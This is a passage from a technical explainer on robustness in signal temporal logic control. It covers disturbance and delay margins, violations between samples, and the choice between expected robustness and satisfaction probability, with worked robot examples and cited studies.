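Over ten steps, the margin covers per-step errors of just under 15 cm with feedback, 3 cm in open loop, and 2.6 mm in the unstable case.

Das and colleagues derive similar bounds in continuous time for linear systems dx/dt = Ax + d, where d is the disturbance. The deviation at time t is the integral of e^(A(t−s))·d(s) over all earlier times s. If the system has a single state that decays at rate c, and the disturbance never exceeds ε, the deviation is at most ε(1 − e^(−ct))/c. This bound levels off at ε/c, as the error does with feedback. If the state grows at rate c instead, the bound is ε(e^(ct) − 1)/c, which grows without limit.

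In one example, a self-driving car must stay at least 3 m from a fire truck at an intersection for ten seconds. The method gives a limit of 2.09 m/s for the disturbance to the car's velocity. In simulation, the car avoided a collision when the disturbance was within this limit and collided when the disturbance was 3 m/s. These runs are consistent with the limit, but they don't show where between 2.09 and 3 m/s the car would first fail.

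The calculation is less reliable for other kinds of formula. It checks a family of trajectories, each shifted from the undisturbed one by a fixed fraction of the error bound. This is enough for a requirement such as "always stay 3 m away", because every position within the bounds lies on one of these trajectories. It may not be enough for an "eventually" requirement, because a disturbance that changes direction could keep the robot out of its target at every moment, even if each trajectory in the family reaches the target at some time.

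### When the higher-scoring plan is more fragile

Two plans with the same robustness can tolerate very different disturbances. Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a corridor or a hall. Both routes take ten steps, with up to 5 cm of new error per step, and both plans have a margin of 30 cm. Floor markers in the corridor let the robot halve its error at each step, but the hall has no markers, so all the error accumulates. The corridor plan can therefore tolerate about 15 cm of new error per step, while the hall plan can tolerate only 3 cm, which is less than the 5 cm that may occur.

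If the hall is wider and allows a margin of 0.45 m, robustness maximization chooses it over the corridor, where the margin is 0.3 m. But after ten steps the error can reach 0.5 m in the hall, which exceeds the margin, while in the corridor it stays below 0.1 m. Only the corridor plan is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the requirement, even though its robustness score is lower.

One response is to maximize the tolerated disturbance directly, which is the aim of *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). Tumova and colleagues describe a method that searches simultaneously for a controller and the largest disturbance bound it can withstand. These methods must consider every trajectory the disturbance could cause, which is harder than scoring one plan.

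Measured tolerance can also depend on the choice of units. Das and colleagues apply the same numerical bound to every component of the disturbance. If the components have different units, changing one unit changes which disturbances fall within the bound.

### Tightening the formula

A designer can reserve part of the margin for tracking errors before planning starts.

1. Choose the feedback controller that will keep the robot close to its plan.
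2. Calculate a bound eₖ on the tracking error at each step k.
3. Rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, then replace each condition μ ≥ 0 at step k with μ ≥ L·eₖ.
4. Find a plan that satisfies the tightened formula on the undisturbed model.
5. Run the feedback controller around that plan.

With an error bound of 0.1 m, the loading robot's plan must come within 0.9 m of g instead of 1 m, and stay at least 0.6 m from the obstacle instead of 0.5 m. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes a baseline method that shrinks goals and enlarges obstacles in this way. The disturbances in that paper are random, and the error bound holds for the whole trajectory with a chosen probability.

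Tightening also simplifies planning. In *Multi-agent Motion Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), the planner needs only a bound on how far each robot may stray from its reference path. It doesn't need a detailed model of the robot, because the tracking controller handles the dynamics.

The drawback is that fewer plans are allowed. If the loading robot drove open loop, its error bound would be 0.5 m after ten steps, and a plan that reached g at step ten would have to come within 0.5 m of it. With a bound above 1 m, no plan would be allowed, although the real robot might often succeed.

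A feedback controller that tracks the plan more closely uses up less of its margin. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) compares two controllers for a simulated quadrotor in wind that could accelerate it by up to 1 m/s². The position error bounds were 0.32 m and 0.58 m, so a plan with a margin of 0.4 m would be guaranteed to be safe only with the first controller.

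Yuan and Liu also save space by letting the bound shrink over time. A quadrotor that starts slightly off its path needs more clearance at first than later, once the controller has corrected the offset. They add a constant margin for factors such as the quadrotor's size. Their equations of motion don't include wind or errors in the mass, so the designer would have to allow for these separately.

If the assumed error bound is too small, the guarantee is lost. Suppose the feedback removes only a tenth of the old error per step instead of half. The error bound then rises towards 0.5 m and passes the original 0.3 m margin at the ninth step. In *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking*, a disturbance whose limit was six times the assumed one pushed the tracking error outside the calculated bound. If the assumed bound is too large, the guarantee holds, but the robot takes unnecessary detours or the planner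 finds no plan.

### Planning against the worst disturbance

A planner can search for the inputs that give the best result under the worst allowed disturbance, instead of calculating an error bound in advance. In *Formal Controller Synthesis for Wastewater Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Soudjani and colleagues applied this to a model of part of Barcelona's sewer network, where the disturbance was the error in the rain forecast. They had already tried it on a smaller, three-tank model in *Robust Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic constraints*.

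The larger model had nine tanks: one real tank and eight that represented sewage held in groups of pipes. The controller set four flows through gates every 300 seconds and planned 18 steps, or 90 minutes, ahead. The formula covered two pipes that could overflow into the streets, and it required any overflow from either pipe to return to zero within five steps.

The controller minimized a weighted sum of gate use, street flooding and pollution reaching the sea, minus five times the robustness. After each step, it measured the state of the network, kept the inputs it had already applied and planned again for the remaining time.

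Farahani and colleagues tried two ways of handling the worst case:

- The sampling method draws random forecast errors and finds the inputs with the lowest cost in the worst of those cases. It can miss a worse case that it didn't draw.
- The dual method replaces the worst-case cost with an upper bound that the solver can minimize directly. The resulting problem is not convex, so they solved it approximately.

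The first and longest solve with the dual method took 236.4 s, less than the 300 s between control steps. In the same time, the sampling method could handle 150 samples. Farahani and colleagues ran the sampling method 100 times and found large differences between the resulting trajectories.

Including robustness in the objective greatly reduced the overflow from one pipe and eliminated it from the other. But even without the formula, no plotted overflow lasted longer than 25 minutes, or five steps, so the controller probably met the timing requirement in that case too.

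They also prove that the controlled system satisfies the formula if the planning problem has a solution at every step with the formula as a hard constraint. The dual method drops this constraint and includes only the robustness term. Since the controller could trade robustness against the other costs, someone has to check that the robustness is positive.

The worst-case guarantee covers only the disturbances in the assumed set. In the simulations, the forecast errors ranged from 0 to 1 in the model's rain units, the same range the controller assumed, so the tests don't show what happens in a heavier storm. If the assumed range is too wide, the controller prepares for more rain than actually falls.

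Worst-case planning can also be too cautious if it fixes the whole input sequence in advance. In the open-loop robot example, the planner would have to allow for 0.5 m of error by the tenth step, even if the robot could measure its position and correct its course after every second.

### Replanning during the task

Replanning uses new measurements to stop errors from accumulating. If the open-loop robot measures its position exactly and makes a new plan every three steps, its error can't exceed 0.15 m before the next plan, so a margin of 0.3 m is enough. Each new plan must take into account what has already happened. If the robot came too close to an obstacle at the second step, no later plan can satisfy the "always" requirement.

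There may also be no satisfying plan left. If a gust pushes the loading robot 3 m back with one second to go, the robot can't reach g in time. The proof for the Barcelona controller assumes, but doesn't show, that a solution exists at every step.

Computing delays also use up some of the margin, because the robot has to continue with its old plan while the solver runs. Smith and Leahy note that the complexity of mixed-integer programming grows exponentially with the formula's time bound and number of predicates. They developed an alternative based on satisfiability modulo theories, which combines logical search with arithmetic. On planning problems for teams of robots, it was 50–96% faster than the open-source mixed-integer solver SCIP but slower than the commercial solver Gurobi.

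A controller can replan without an error bound, but then there is no guarantee that it meets the requirement between updates. Replanning also doesn't correct the model, so each new plan contains the same error. If the robot is heavier than in the model and always stops 0.1 m late, it will still stop late in front of the obstacle after replanning.

### How small a change can cause a violation

In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) tested how far a system's parameters can change before its controller violates an STL formula. In their introductory example, a controller keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart with a force of 10 N. When they raised the force to 20 N without changing the controller, the pole fell.

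One definition of a controller's tolerance is the largest set of parameter changes for which every possible trajectory has a robustness of at least zero. This set can have an irregular shape, and computing it exactly is impractical, so one approach is to search for the smallest change that causes a violation.

The search has two layers. The upper layer selects a parameter change, such as a heavier cart or stronger wind, and the lower layer searches for the trajectory with the lowest robustness in the changed system. The upper layer uses this result to choose the next changes, searching for violations closer to the original parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared random sampling with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that concentrates new samples around the best earlier ones.

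The benchmark contains eight simulated systems. The tests excluded the lane-keeping system, which took too long to run, and covered 12 combinations of system and controller from the other seven. Some controllers used classical methods and others used reinforcement learning. Each search method ran three times on each combination and tried 100 parameter changes per run. The table gives the distance to the smallest violating change that either method found when two parameters could vary.

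| System | Classical controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Car on a circular track | – | 0.10 |
| Car on a straight track | – | 0.14 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Engine air and fuel control | none found | none found |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 0.30 |

These distances are normalized, so 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% change. A follow-up study, *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), reports that reducing the steering factor of the car on the straight track by 17% and its speed factor by 18% corresponds to a distance of 0.190.

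Zhang and colleagues observe that classical controllers generally had larger safe regions than learned ones. However, a safe region's size is different from the distance to its nearest edge. In the water tank, a much smaller change was enough to cause a violation with the classical controller than with the learned one. They also found that robustness tended to fall gradually with classical controllers and more abruptly with learned ones.

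The 2024 study tested learned controllers for six systems and found violations at distances as small as 0.020 for the lunar lander and 0.296 for the water tank. The direction of a change mattered as well as its size. For the car on the straight track, the lowest robustness found under a change at a distance of 0.190 was still positive, at 0.130, but a smaller change in another direction, at a distance of 0.156, caused a violation.

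A violation found by the search proves that the simulated controller can fail under that change, but the search can miss violations because it covers only some of the possible changes and trajectories. Since the controllers came from many different design methods, the results don't show whether maximizing STL robustness makes a controller more or less tolerant of such changes.

### Comparing planned and achieved robustness

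A designer can measure how much of the margin a real robot uses by recording its trajectory and scoring it with the same formula as the plan. If the plan has a robustness of 0.30 m and the recorded trajectory has 0.18 m, the robot must have strayed at least 0.12 m from its plan, because moving the robot changes a signed distance by at most the distance moved. But if the plan and trajectory both score 0.30 m, the robot may still have strayed a long way at moments that didn't affect the score, so the tracking error has to be recorded too. *Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Time-Varying Robustness* (2024) lists robustness beside the maximum tracking error for its test missions, so the two can be compared.

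Simulations can test whether a margin is large enough only for the errors they include. Yuan and Liu, Das and colleagues, Farahani and colleagues and both studies by Zhang and colleagues all rely on simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of differences between simulated and real robots, says actuators, hardware design and control software can all contribute to these differences. It recommends using the same software in simulation and on the robot, and starting with less dynamic movements. Slower first runs also let the designer measure the tracking error before relying on the margin at full speed. If the error at full speed exceeds the assumed bound, the designer has to recalculate the bound and plan again, even if every recorded run satisfied the formula.

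## Delays and behaviour between samples

A robot can follow its planned path exactly and still be in the wrong place because it is late. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s puts it 0.6 m behind its planned position. If the plan has a margin of 0.3 m, this deviation is twice the margin.

Whether the late robot violates the formula depends on what else runs on its own schedule. The robot passes a fixed obstacle at the same distance as it would if it were on time. But suppose a cart follows the robot down an aisle, both at 2 m/s and 0.8 m apart, and the formula requires them to always stay at least 0.5 m apart, so the margin is 0.3 m. If the robot sets off 0.3 s late and the cart leaves on time, the gap shrinks to 0.2 m, which violates the formula.

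### Measuring tolerance to delay

Temporal robustness measures how far a trajectory can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. Let χ(φ, t) be +1 if the trajectory satisfies φ at time t and −1 if it doesn't. The two versions are

- θ⁻(φ, t) = χ(φ, t) · the largest d such that χ(φ, t′) = χ(φ, t) for all t′ from t − d to t
- θ⁺(φ, t) = χ(φ, t) · the largest d such that χ(φ, t′) = χ(φ, t) for all t′ from t to t + d.

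A robot running d seconds late is now where the plan had it d seconds ago. The left version, θ⁻, therefore gives the tolerated delay, and the right version, θ⁺, the tolerated head start. Evaluating a delay also requires a state from before the trajectory began. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the initial state, as if the robot had been waiting at its starting point.

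Ordinary robustness, which Wang and colleagues call spatial robustness, can rank the plan that tolerates less delay higher. Suppose two robots must each come within 1 m of the loading point g at some time in the next 10 seconds. The first drives straight toward g at 2 m/s and reaches it exactly at the deadline. The second enters the zone after 3 seconds and parks 0.9 m from g. The first has a spatial robustness of 1 m and the second only 0.1 m, but the first fails if it is delayed by more than 0.5 seconds, while the second can be delayed by up to 7 seconds.

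| Robot | Spatial robustness | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches g at the deadline | 1.0 m | 0.5 s |
| Parks early near the edge of the zone | 0.1 m | 7 s |

Maximizing spatial robustness favours the first robot, although half a second of wheel slip or computing time uses up its whole tolerance.

The measured tolerance also depends on which signals are shifted. If the robot and the cart are equally late, the gap between them stays at 0.8 m, so the danger cannot be detected by shifting the whole trajectory. A delay of 0.15 s in the robot alone removes the margin. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) handles separate delays by requiring the formula to hold for every combination of individual shifts within given bounds.

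Another version computes temporal robustness for each predicate and combines the values with the usual minimums and maximums. This can understate how much delay is tolerable. In the original straight drive at 1 m/s, the loading robot is in the zone only at the sample t = 8. It could run two seconds late and still meet the deadline, but this version gives a tolerance of zero because the predicate does not hold at any earlier sample.

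### Planning for delays

With a known linear model, mixed-integer programming can maximize temporal robustness directly. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) does this while guaranteeing a chosen minimum. Its encoding counts consecutive samples at which a condition holds or fails. If a robot is in the loading zone from sample 3 to sample 10, the count at sample 10 is seven earlier samples, so the robot could arrive seven steps later and still be there at sample 10. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) covers delays and head starts in a single score. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) uses similar counters to measure how far a plan has to relax the formula's time windows.

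Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for systems with unknown dynamics. The learner maximized either the probability that the trajectory tolerates a delay of δ steps or the expected value of the lowest spatial robustness over all delays up to δ. For delays of up to 0.3 s, the second objective would be 0.4 m for the robot that reaches g at the deadline, since a 0.3 s delay would leave it 0.6 m short of g at that time.

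Both objectives were tested on a simulated warehouse robot that moves between the cells of a grid. In the reaching task, the robot had to reach a storage area within a time limit and stay there for two steps, with δ = 2. In the patrolling task, it had to visit each of two loading stations within every three-step window, with δ = 1. Each policy was trained for 10,000 episodes and then evaluated on 1,000 simulated trajectories.

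| Task and objective | Satisfied the formula | Tolerated a delay of δ | Mean spatial robustness | Mean temporal robustness (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 | 8.78 |
| Reaching, second | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 | 8.15 |
| Patrolling, first | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 | −3.76 |
| Patrolling, second | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 | −3.63 |

In the reaching task, almost every successful trajectory tolerated the delay. The second objective drew the robot to the centre of the storage area, which raised its spatial robustness. Wang and colleagues consider the differences between the two objectives statistically insignificant. They calculated the tolerance from recorded trajectories rather than by delaying the robot in simulation. They also didn't train a policy on spatial robustness alone, so the results don't show how much either objective improved the tolerance.

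The training reward doesn't quite match the first objective either. For an "eventually" task, each step earns e^β if the inner condition holds under every delay up to δ, and 1 otherwise. For any β, a policy's expected total depends only on the average number of steps that earn e^β, though Wang and colleagues argue that the learned policy approaches the optimal one as β grows. A policy that collects ten such steps in half its runs and none in the others therefore beats one that collects three in every run, although only the second always succeeds. This reward encourages long stays, and the robot did remain in the storage area until the end, well beyond the required two steps.

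### A collision between two good samples

Even a robot that stays on schedule can violate the formula between samples. Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s, the planner samples its position once per second, and the robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle. One sample falls 1 m before the obstacle and the next 1 m after it. Both have a margin of +0.5 m, but halfway between them the robot drives through the obstacle, where the margin is −0.5 m.

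Checking "eventually" only at sample times is conservative. A sample in the loading zone means the robot is there at that moment, but the planner misses any visit that falls entirely between two samples. It may then reject a good plan or take a detour to place a sample inside the zone.

### A correction based on speed

A speed limit bounds how much can happen between samples. Let v be the robot's top speed and T the sampling period. No instant is further than T/2 from the nearest sample, so the robot is never more than vT/2 from a sampled position. If the predicate function changes at most L times as fast as the position, its value can fall by at most LvT/2. A condition that must always hold therefore holds at every instant if its margin at every sample is at least

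LvT/2.

In the example, L = 1 and the required margin is 1 m, so the planner rejects the path through the obstacle. No smaller correction works for every path, because the margin on this path falls by exactly 1 m from a sample to the midpoint.

The correction is too cautious for other paths. Every sample must be at least 1.5 m from the obstacle. If the samples still fall 1 m before and 1 m after the closest point, a straight path must pass 1.12 m to the side of the obstacle, although 0.5 m would be enough.

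In a corridor, the correction can make the problem infeasible. If the robot must stay 0.5 m from both walls, a corridor 1 m wide is just wide enough for a robot driving along the centre line. With the correction at 2 m/s, the corridor has to be wider:

| Sampling period (s) | Required margin at samples (m) | Narrowest corridor allowed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
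| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

A 2.4 m corridor is therefore infeasible with one sample per second and feasible with two, but extra samples lengthen the solving time. Lowering the speed limit also shrinks the correction, but the robot may then miss a deadline. The loading robot starts 7.02 m from the edge of its zone, so it needs a speed limit of at least 0.702 m/s to arrive within ten seconds.

### When samples are enough

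Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, gave general conditions for drawing conclusions about a continuous signal from its samples. MITL, or metric interval temporal logic, is a restricted form of metric temporal logic. They assume a known function E that limits how far the signal can move in a given time:

|x(t) − x(t′)| ≤ E(|t − t′|).

For a robot with top speed v, E is v times the elapsed time. The robustness computed from the samples must be greater than the distance the signal can move between two samples.

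Samples must also be close enough together to fall within the formula's time windows. Suppose a formula requires a valve to stay closed from 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, but the samples fall on whole seconds, so none lies in the window. By the usual convention, the minimum over an empty set is +∞, so the requirement's robustness is +∞ whatever the valve does. An "eventually" requirement over the same window gets −∞. Fainekos and Pappas exclude windows that consist of a single instant, which samples would be especially likely to miss.

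Fainekos and Pappas (2009) also approximate the continuous-time robustness itself, for formulas with closed time windows. Brim, Vejpustek and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) that the error in this approximation is inversely proportional to the sampling rate. Similarly, halving T halves the speed-based correction.

### Adding up violations between samples

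A planner can keep a running total of violations between samples instead of requiring extra margin at the samples. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* adds such totals to the system model as extra states. Successive convexification solves a series of convex problems, each approximating the original problem around the latest plan. The planner chooses states and inputs at a few nodes, and numerical integration computes the motion between them.

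For an "always" requirement over a window of length |I|, let m(t) be the margin at time t. The extra state ξ starts at zero and grows according to

dξ/dt = min(m(t), 0)² / |I|.

The variable ξ grows only while the margin is negative, so for a continuous margin it ends at zero if and only if the requirement holds throughout. For the robot that drives through the obstacle, ξ rises to 0.042 between the two samples, although the margin is +0.5 m at both.

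For "eventually", one extra state adds up the squared positive margins, and another tracks the geometric mean of the squared shortfalls. Computing the geometric mean requires a logarithm, which is undefined at zero, so the method adds a small constant ε to each squared shortfall. The final score is positive if the sum exceeds the geometric mean. A trajectory that never enters the region can't get a positive score, but one that enters it only briefly may get a negative score.

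The paper's full score for "always" has a more serious problem, because it also includes a geometric mean of the positive margins. Suppose the margin is 0.5 m for 9.9 seconds and −0.1 m for the remaining 0.1 seconds. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and the other smoothing constant close to zero, the score is about +0.47 despite the violation. The paper acknowledges that this construction is "not strictly exact" and recommends either adding small safety buffers and giving more weight to the accumulated violation, or using only the accumulated violation, as the experiments do for their "always" requirements.

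### Experiments and running times

The first three experiments used a simplified vehicle with a speed limit of 6 m/s, and the fourth used a more detailed quadrotor model.

| Task | Duration (s) | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid two regions | 7 | 6 |
| Eventually visit three waypoints | 12 | 7 |
| Stay below 2 m/s until reaching a charging station | 5.5 | 6 |
| Visit two moving waypoints and pass three moving gaps | 7.3 | 32 |

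The plotted trajectories satisfied the formula in all four tasks. In the first task, the nodes were 1.4 seconds apart, so the speed-based correction would have been 4.2 m, more than the 3 m width of each forbidden region. For the quadrotor, the solver also adjusted the flight time, reducing it from an initial guess of 10 seconds.

The paper reports no running times, but *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, by the same researchers, gives them for a related method. That method has no extra states and evaluates the formula at all the intermediate points from the numerical integration. On a charging-station task with five nodes, the solver took ten iterations on a laptop. Solving the convex problems took 15.35 ms in total, and integrating the motion and evaluating the formula took 0.97 ms.

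However, the intermediate points still form a grid. In that task there were 41 of them, about 0.27 seconds apart, and the quadrotor could travel 2.7 m between neighbouring points at its speed limit of 10 m/s. The paper describes its guarantee as holding up to the accuracy of the integration, but even exact integration can miss a collision between points. For example, one-second steps are enough to integrate the motion of a robot at constant speed exactly, but the robot can still hit an obstacle between two steps. A designer who uses this method for obstacle avoidance needs either a finer grid or the speed-based correction.

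The extra states integrate the violation, so an accurate result includes what happens between the points, provided the integration steps are short enough to catch a brief violation. The accumulated violation must also end at zero, but the solver doesn't enforce this strictly because it treats violations as weighted penalties. A violation of 1 cm that lasts for 1% of the window adds only 10⁻⁶ to the total, which a loose numerical tolerance could hide. A small buffer around each obstacle guards against this.

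The guarantee also assumes that the real vehicle follows the model on time. In the quadrotor task, the gaps are 2 m wide and move at up to 3 m/s. If the quadrotor is 0.3 seconds late, a gap could have moved up to 0.9 m, almost half its width. One alternative surveyed in the successive-convexification paper addresses both timing problems. It plans temporally robust routes for several robots as Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points. Each curve stays within the smallest convex region containing its control points, so if that region is free of obstacles, the whole curve is too.

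## Expected robustness and the probability of satisfaction

The corrections for tracking error and delay all need a known upper limit on the error or delay. Gusts and wheel slip often have no known limit, and can only be described by how likely different values are. A controller that repeats a task under these conditions produces a different trajectory each time, and therefore a different robustness. The designer can then maximize either the expected robustness, which is the average over all possible runs, or the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run satisfies the formula.

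Tumova and colleagues describe methods that maximize the probability of satisfaction under random disturbances, and methods that guarantee satisfaction in the worst case under bounded ones. Ignoring the randomness can make satisfaction unlikely. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tested a baseline that planned a satisfying trajectory for the undisturbed model and tracked it with feedback. The baseline had very low satisfaction probabilities under random noise because the system hit obstacles or missed its goal. The paper's method tightened each predicate to allow for random deviations and reached 100% satisfaction on all four benchmarks.

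### A higher average with more violations

Suppose the designer of the loading robot has to choose among three policies, which are rules for selecting control inputs from the robot's measurements. Policy A always stops the robot 0.9 m from the loading point g, just inside the 1 m zone. Policy B takes a ramp that usually brings the robot within 0.1 m of g, but in one run out of ten the wheels slip and the robot stops 1.1 m away. Policy C takes a steeper ramp, where the wheels slip in seven runs out of ten.

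| Policy | Robustness | Expected robustness | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always +0.1 | 0.10 | 100% |
| B | +0.9 in 90% of runs, −0.1 in 10% | 0.80 | 90% |
| C | +0.9 in 30% of runs, −0.1 in 70% | 0.20 | 30% |

Maximizing expected robustness selects B, and even C scores higher than A. With these two scores, a ramp that worked in just over 20% of runs would still have higher expected robustness than the policy that never fails, because a large margin in one run can offset a violation in another when the scores are averaged. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximize the satisfaction probability and report expected robustness only as an additional measure.

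B may still be the better choice if a failed run has minor consequences, for example because the robot can try again. But if the formula requires the robot to avoid people, extra clearance in nine runs doesn't help the person the robot hits in the tenth.

### What the average guarantees

A high average does put a lower limit on the satisfaction probability. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for any score U that is at most zero on every violating run. Let P be the satisfaction probability and M > 0 the highest possible score. Then

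P ≥ E[U]/M,

where E[U] is the expected score. To prove it, split the expected score into two parts:

E[U] = P · (average score of satisfying runs) + (1 − P) · (average score of violating runs).

The first average is at most M and the second is at most zero, so E[U] ≤ P · M. Dividing by M gives the bound.

Ordinary robustness meets the condition on U. If 0.9 is the highest score available, the bound for B is 0.80/0.9, or 89%, close to the true 90%. For A it is 0.10/0.9, or 11%, although A never fails. The bound is loose for A because a low average can come from either frequent violations or small margins. The proof needs only an upper limit on the scores a policy can get, so a designer who knows that A never scores above 0.1 can use M = 0.1 for A, which raises its bound to 100%.

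Krsmanović and Finkbeiner derived the bound for a reinforcement learning method whose specifications combine STL formulas in a tree, using operators such as "first this, then that". Much of the reward at each step is the change in the robustness of the trajectory so far. These changes add up to the final robustness minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. The learner also receives a penalty for each moment it breaks a safety condition. Maximizing the total reward therefore maximizes the expected value of U, which is the suitably scaled final robustness minus these penalties.

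Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a stronger result for deterministic systems with finitely many actions. If almost every starting state allows some trajectory with U > 0, a policy that maximizes the reward satisfies the specification with probability 1. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one trajectory, so the policy always picks one with a positive score. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner warn that this result fails in stochastic settings. There, a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin and otherwise fails with a score near zero can beat one that always succeeds by a small margin, as B beats A.

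A larger penalty for violations can reverse the ranking. Subtracting an extra K from the score of each violating run lowers B's average to 0.80 − 0.1K, which is below A's when K is greater than 7. The penalty has to grow as the difference in reliability shrinks. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 before the penalty, K must be at least 200 to ensure that the policy with the highest penalized average has a satisfaction probability within one percentage point of the best available.

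### A proof that the two objectives agree

Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing expected robustness can also maximize the satisfaction probability. Their proposition covers formulas of the form "eventually ψ". It describes the system by its recent history, meaning the last few regions it has visited, and makes three assumptions:

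- The recent history settles whether ψ holds.
- Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
- If one history is closer than another to satisfying ψ, or further inside the set of histories that satisfy it, its robustness is at least as likely to exceed any given value.

In effect, the proof writes the expected robustness as

p · m − (1 − p) · v,

where p is the satisfaction probability, m the average margin of successful runs and v the average shortfall of failed ones. Increasing p while m and v stay fixed raises this expression, since both are positive. Jones and colleagues conclude that a policy with a higher expected robustness also has a higher satisfaction probability.

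But changing the policy usually also changes m and v. Switching from B to A raises p from 0.9 to 1 but lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1, so the expected robustness falls.

The three assumptions don't rule this out. Suppose a robot, treated as a point, starts 0.1 m outside each of two square loading bays, one 0.2 m wide and the other 1.8 m wide. It may use either bay and has time for one move. A move to the small bay always succeeds and ends at the bay's centre, with a margin of 0.1. A move to the large bay succeeds nine times out of ten and ends at that bay's centre, with a margin of 0.9. When it fails, the robot stays where it is, with a margin of −0.1.

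The robot's current region determines whether it is in a bay, and all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Both bays are one move from the start and score higher than it, so the third assumption also holds. Yet expected robustness is highest for the large bay, while the probability of satisfaction is highest for the small one. The proposition is therefore false as stated. It becomes true if we also assume that m and v are the same for every policy, which happens, for example, when all successes have one score and all failures have another.

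### Partial credit during learning

The experiments in the same paper give a better reason to maximize robustness. Jones and colleagues trained one policy to maximize expected robustness and another to maximize the probability of satisfaction, using a simulated robot that had to enter a green region and a blue region every four time units. After 1,200 training runs, the policy trained for robustness satisfied the formula in all 500 test runs, while the other policy satisfied it in none. On an easier task, in which the robot had to reach a blue region and then stay out of it for a while, both policies always succeeded.

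A policy that maximized the satisfaction probability could not have done worse than the other one, but Jones and colleagues point out that their learning algorithm guarantees the maximum only after infinitely many training runs. With the probability objective, a run that doesn't satisfy the formula earns zero reward however close it comes, so the learner searches at random until it happens to satisfy the formula. With robustness, a near miss earns more than a run that comes nowhere near, so the learner can improve on it. When no policy can satisfy the formula, all of them have a satisfaction probability of zero, but robustness still distinguishes between them.

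*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. A simulated robot moved between the cells of a grid and went in the chosen direction with probability 0.93. In the reachability task, it had seven steps to reach a corner area of a 36-cell grid. In the repeated-visit task, it had to visit each of two cells in a 16-cell grid at least once in every three consecutive time steps. The two policies for the reachability task had 1,700 training runs each, and the two for the repeated-visit task had 2,000 each. The last column applies Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's bound to the measured averages.

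| Task | Objective | Satisfied | Mean robustness | Lower bound from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Probability | 99.9% | 0.523 | 34.9% |
| Reachability | Robustness | 100% | 1.497 | 99.8% |
| Repeated visits | Probability | 73.2% | 0.084 | 16.8% |
| Repeated visits | Robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 | 84.4% |

In the reachability task, the policy trained for robustness went on to the far corner, where the score is 1.5, while the other policy typically stopped just inside the area. Seven steps were enough for either, so the extra margin did not reduce reliability.

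In the repeated-visit task, the robot is always at the centre of a cell, and the centre of a target cell is 0.5 from its edge, so every successful run scores exactly 0.5. No policy can gain a larger margin by accepting more violations, so a conflict like the one between A and B cannot arise. The difference between 73.2% and 93.6% is evidence that robustness makes learning faster. It doesn't show which objective would give the more reliable policy if both were fully optimized.

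Longer training may close the gap. Wang and colleagues studied delays in a similar patrolling task, where a probability objective and a robustness objective did about equally well after 10,000 training runs. But both objectives also required tolerance to delay, so these results are only roughly comparable with those from 2016.

### Exponential rewards and risk

The 2016 policies were not trained on expected robustness or satisfaction probability directly. Q-learning maximizes a sum of rewards, one for each step, but the robustness of an "eventually" formula is a maximum over time. Aksaray and colleagues replaced the maximum with the log-sum-exp approximation and then dropped its logarithm, which leaves a sum of exponentials. If r is the robustness of the inner formula at a given step, the reward for that step is

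- e^(βr) for "eventually"
- −e^(−βr) for "always".

The probability objective replaces r with 1 if the inner formula holds and 0 if it doesn't. All the experiments used β = 50.

Dropping the logarithm does not change the ranking of policies when each policy has only one possible trajectory, because the logarithm preserves the order of the sums. For random trajectories, the proof treats maximizing E[g], where g is the sum of exponentials for one run, as equivalent to maximizing E[(1/β) ln g]. But the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms by an amount that depends on how widely g varies, so the two objectives can rank policies differently.

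A single time step is enough to show this. The formula is "eventually". One policy always scores +0.5, and the other scores +0.9 with probability 0.1 and −0.5 otherwise.

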